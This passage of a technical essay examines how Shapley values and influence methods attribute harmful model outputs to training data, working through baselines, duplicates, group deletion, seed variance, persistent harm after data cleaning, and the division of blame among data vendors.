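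The judge's score probably comes closest to measuring what most audits are about, but it requires sampling. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) notes that a margin between two labels needs no sampling, while sampled replies can be open-ended but introduce random error and mistakes by the judge. With 1,000 replies per model, an estimated probability of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.015, which is larger than the variation of 0.01 between seeds assumed earlier.

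The same paper also points out that harmful actions may be rare either because a model prefers to refuse or because it seldom clearly refuses or takes the harmful action. The margin reflects only the preference, so it can miss the second cause.

Measuring refusal by a fixed phrase adds another problem. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) measured refusal in a small Llama model by the log-probability of the words "I can't", which was very low even for prompts the model refused. In one experiment, the fitted threshold between refused and answered prompts was about −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion. With such a utility, a document that taught the model to say "I can't" instead of "I'm sorry" could get a large value without making the model any safer.

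### The baseline and the missing documents

Shapley values add up to the difference between the full model's score and a baseline, which is the score before the training under audit. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of practically zero in an untrained model, 0.31 after pretraining and 0.41 after fine-tuning. An audit of the fine-tuning data uses the pretrained model's score as the baseline, so it divides 0.10 among the fine-tuning documents and doesn't attribute the other 0.31 to any document.

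If the audit starts from the untrained model instead, it has to divide the whole 0.41 among all the data. If the pretraining data is one player and the fine-tuning data is the other, and fine-tuning alone would never produce the reply, the fine-tuning data gets 0.05, half of what it got before, and the pretraining data gets 0.36.

Much of that 0.36 would go to documents from which the model learned to write at all. Wang and colleagues, who devised In-Run Data Shapley, found that general text contributes a relatively large amount early in training, whatever the query, because the model learns grammar and common knowledge from it. Subtracting the score of a harmless reply to the same prompt, as suggested earlier, would remove some of this contribution.

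Shapley values cannot attribute a harmful output to documents missing from the training data, whatever the baseline. Suppose the pretrained model gives the harmful reply a probability of 0.60, and fine-tuning on 100 refusals lowers it to 0.41. Each refusal has a value of −0.0019, so the auditor would find no document to blame, although 500 refusals might have lowered the probability to 0.05.

The auditor could measure the effect of leaving out the extra refusals by training another model with them included. But the responsibility for leaving them out belongs to whoever put the dataset together, and that person is not a player in the game, so they receive no Shapley value.

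### Deleting documents

A Shapley value averages a document's contribution over every subset of the data, whereas a deletion is a single change to the full set. The two can differ by any amount. In each row of this table, documents A and B together raise the probability of a harmful output by 0.40:

| How A and B combine | Rise with A alone | Rise with B alone | Shapley value of each | Fall if the auditor deletes A |
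|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Each adds its own share | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The values are the same in every row, so they cannot tell the auditor which case applies.

Duplicates also make a ranked list misleading. Suppose five documents each add 0.02 to the probability of the harmful output, and a set of twenty near-duplicates adds a further 0.30 as long as at least one of them remains. Each of the five has a Shapley value of 0.02, and each near-duplicate has a value of 0.015. An auditor who deleted every document with a value above 0.018 would remove only the five and leave most of the harm in place. The values of the top 24 documents add up to 0.385, but deleting them all would lower the probability by only 0.10, because one near-duplicate would remain. Deleting the 25th would lower it by another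 0.30.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* why no formula can recover the effect of a deletion from Shapley values alone. A game with $n$ players has a utility for each of its $2^n$ subsets, and the Shapley calculation reduces these utilities to $n$ numbers. The utilities can therefore change in $2^n-n-1$ independent directions (more than a million for twenty sources) without changing any Shapley value. In one of their examples, three documents each have a Shapley value of zero, while the utility of any two of them can be any number.

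They argue that real training produces far more orderly games than this. They also conclude that how useful Shapley values are for choosing which data to keep depends on the dataset. The usual rule, keeping the examples with the highest values, was sometimes no better than choosing at random on ordinary datasets of fairly even quality. It worked better as the researchers added more wrong labels, since a bad label harms almost every prediction and a single value per example is enough to identify it.

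The rule fails on cleaner data because accuracy on a test set combines many different tasks. Two examples can have the same overall value but help with different test items. For one such pair, the correlation between their values on individual items was 0.18. Adding up values also doesn't account for overlap between examples, so the rule can select duplicates or examples from a single class.

Values for a single test item are more informative, which is encouraging for audits of single outputs. Tian and colleagues assume that each training example either never harms or never helps the prediction for a given item. In a check with logistic regression, fewer than 0.2% of the sampled contributions broke this assumption, even for the worst training example. Under the assumption, they prove that a model trained on a subset will usually get the item right if the subset's values sum to more than some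 threshold, and wrong otherwise.

However, this guarantee applies to subsets drawn at random, and an auditor chooses which documents to delete. A random half of the data in the example above would almost certainly include at least one of the twenty near-duplicates, but the auditor wants to know about the rare subset that includes none.

Tian and colleagues turn this result into a selection method called NASH. It chooses a set $M$ of a given size to maximise

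$$\sum_{v}-\exp\big(-\lambda\,\hat u_v(M)\big)$$

where $\hat u_v(M)$ is the sum of the chosen examples' Shapley values for test item $v$, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The curve flattens as the sum grows, so an example adds little if it helps only with items that the chosen set already covers. NASH did better than both random selection and the usual rule at every size in the main tests, which included fine-tuning BERT and Llama 2 to classify text.

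These tests selected data for accuracy rather than safety, but they suggest that an auditor with fifty harmful outputs should keep the fifty lists of values separate. The linearity axiom allows the auditor to add them up, but the total doesn't show which outputs share a cause.

### Effects of whole groups

An auditor who deletes a whole group of documents needs to know their joint effect. Paulo and colleagues note that the influence scores they used to study emergent misalignment give no information about interactions between examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, show how much this can matter. They estimate the effect of removing group $S$ from $N$ examples as

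$$\sum_{i\in S}I_i+\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}\kappa(i,j)$$

where $I_i$ is the ordinary influence of example $i$. The term $\kappa(i,j)$ is large and positive if examples $i$ and $j$ change the model in ways that have similar effects on the output.

They tested this on small models by retraining without each group of similar examples to find the group's true effect. In all six combinations of model and data, the extra term improved the rank correlation with the true effects, by as much as 0.67. They then used the same idea to choose 5% of about 270,000 instructions for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting the examples with the highest ordinary influence gave an average score of 57.3 over seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Including interactions raised the average to 66.9.

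Shapley values can measure the effect of deleting a group of documents better than ordinary influence scores. In the two-document example where either document is enough, the leave-one-out scores add up to zero, but the Shapley values add up to 0.40, which is the effect of deleting both. A group's Shapley values add up to the effect of deleting it if the group does not interact with the rest of the data, but not if text in the group is duplicated outside it, as when a website and a vendor both supplied the same text.

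A group's total can also hide differences among its members. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an estimated effect near zero may come from weak influences or from strong ones that cancel. Suppose a vendor supplied 100 documents that each add 0.003 to the probability of a harmful output and 100 refusals that each subtract 0.003. The vendor's total is zero and deleting all its data changes nothing, but deleting only the first 100 documents would lower the probability by 0.30. Choi and colleagues measured this variation as half the variance of the members' scores, and found that the summed estimate tended to have a larger error where the variation was greater. An auditor could report this half-variance beside each source's total.

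### Harm that remains after cleaning

Even perfect knowledge of the harmful documents may not be enough to produce a safe model. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on datasets with different proportions of unsafe images. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were attempts to draw out unsafe pictures:

| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images generated |
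|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Unsafe training images clearly made the model worse, but they made up 1.2% of the original collection, and removing all of them lowered the rate by only about four points. The filter had missed few unsafe images. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, the rate was still 13.6%. With real photographs from the web instead of synthetic images, it was 23.1%. The researchers suspect that the generator can compose unsafe pictures from individually safe training images.

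Language models can behave similarly. In the experiments by Jiao and colleagues described earlier, a model fine-tuned with no unsafe examples still gave many replies with the worst safety rating.

It is not obvious what blame means in such a case. Suppose an untrained generator produces no unsafe pictures and one trained only on the unsafe images produces them 30% of the time. (Friedrich and colleagues did not train such a model.) With the safe and unsafe images as two players, the Shapley values are:

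$$\phi_{\text{unsafe}}=\frac{30+(20.6-16.6)}{2}=17.0\qquad \phi_{\text{safe}}=\frac{16.6+(20.6-30)}{2}=3.6$$

The unsafe training images get more than four-fifths of the blame, although deleting them would prevent only about a fifth of the unsafe pictures the model generates. The calculation is correct, because a model learns to produce unsafe pictures very well from unsafe images. But it can learn most of the same ability from the safe ones. An image's share of the blame therefore measures how much it contributed to what the model can do, and does not imply that anything is wrong with the image.

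The efficiency constraint also means that the images' Shapley values include effects that come from elsewhere. The generator used a ready-made text encoder to interpret prompts. With no unsafe images in the training data, replacing that encoder with one trained for safety lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. Because the encoder is not a player, the Shapley values attribute its share of the effect to the images.

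The total also depends on the prompts. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe whichever dataset the model was trained on, so an auditor who used only those prompts would find that the unsafe training images made almost no difference. The total depends on the classifier too. For the model trained without unsafe images, the four classifiers gave unsafe rates from 9.2% to 19.3%, although they agreed on which datasets were worse.

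The same unsafe images can also do more harm in a smaller collection. When Friedrich and colleagues put all 96,000 of them in a set of one million images, the rate was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% in the original set of nearly eight million. The number of training steps was the same, so each unsafe image appeared more often during training. An auditor who computes Shapley values must similarly decide whether to keep the number of steps fixed for small subsets or reduce it with the amount of data, and the values will probably depend on that decision.

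Later training can undo some of the benefit of cleaning. Fine-tuning the cleanest model on a small set of entirely safe images raised its rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. An audit of that stage would have to divide the blame for the 8.7-point increase among those safe images.

### The deployed model and the average model

Because results vary with the random seed, Shapley values based on retraining normally average the utility over seeds. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that gives a harmful output a probability of 0.81, and the other half produce one that gives it 0.01. The average is 0.41, so if the baseline is 0.01, the exact Shapley values add up to 0.40. But if the deployed model is one of those that give 0.81, the auditor has a rise of 0.80 to explain, and half of it is due to the random seed.

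Wang and colleagues object that retraining-based values describe what the data contributes to a training procedure, while people usually want to know what it contributed to the model in use. They accept that these values suit questions about the procedure. For decisions about the next training run, the average over training runs matters, because nobody can know in advance how that run will turn out.

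Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the problem as a formula. Let $f$ be a model's score after training on a given dataset and $\hat f$ a prediction made from the dataset alone. The expected squared error is

$$\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can reduce only the left-hand term. In the example above, even a perfect prediction of 0.41 is off by 0.40 in every run.

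They fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the variance is zero and any change in the model must come from a change in the data. They calculate the influence of each example exactly by taking the gradient through the whole training run. When they dropped random sets of 1% of the data, their predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B. Existing methods reached only 0.25 on the images and did no better than guessing on the language model.

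This is a more direct answer than a Shapley value for an auditor who wants to know what a small deletion would have done to the deployed model. However, it would still give scores near zero to two documents that make each other redundant.

Averaging over runs can also hide a document's harmful effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) looks for training examples that greatly change the spread of results across runs without necessarily changing the mean. Suppose that every run gives the harmful output a probability of 0.41 without a certain document, and that adding the document splits the runs evenly between 0.81 and 0.01. The document contributes nothing to the average, but it makes half of the possible models about twice as likely to produce the harmful output. A utility such as the share of runs above 0.5 would detect this.

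An outside auditor might be unable to define any of these games. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) distinguishes between having access to the training algorithm, only to checkpoints, or only to the final model. It notes that the last case is typical when one party trains the model and another carries out the attribution. Without the training algorithm, the auditor could not compute retraining-based Shapley values even with unlimited computing power.

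### Responsibility and payment

The strongest argument for Shapley values is that they handle redundant sources. If two vendors supplied the same harmful text, removing just one copy would not have prevented the harm, so leave-one-out assigns no blame to either vendor. The Shapley value divides the blame equally between them, as the symmetry axiom requires.

The efficiency axiom is also easier to justify here than in decisions about deletion. Tian and colleagues point out that it comes from settings where people can transfer the total, such as a sum of money, to one another. Unlike accuracy, a fine or a licence fee can be transferred, and somebody has to pay or receive every part of it.

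Wang and colleagues concluded from their experiment with rewritten documents that some data owners should receive a share of royalties even for output that does not closely resemble their work.

Payment does not always require such fine detail. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that blanket licences might satisfy some creators' financial interests, while creators who want recognition need attribution to their own work. It concludes that the goals of creators, users and companies conflict too much for any single attribution method, and that these groups should negotiate the criteria for each use.

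The parties would need to negotiate blame in a similar way, because they have an interest in how the auditor sets up the game. The vendor that supplied 99 of the 100 copies of a harmful document in the earlier example would want each supplier to count as one player, because that would roughly halve its share. A developer would prefer a baseline that leaves out its own earlier training.

Shapley values do not measure fault either. One vendor might sell toxic conversations clearly labelled for training a moderation filter, and another might hide the same conversations among ordinary chats. If a developer trains a chatbot on both, the two vendors get the same Shapley value.
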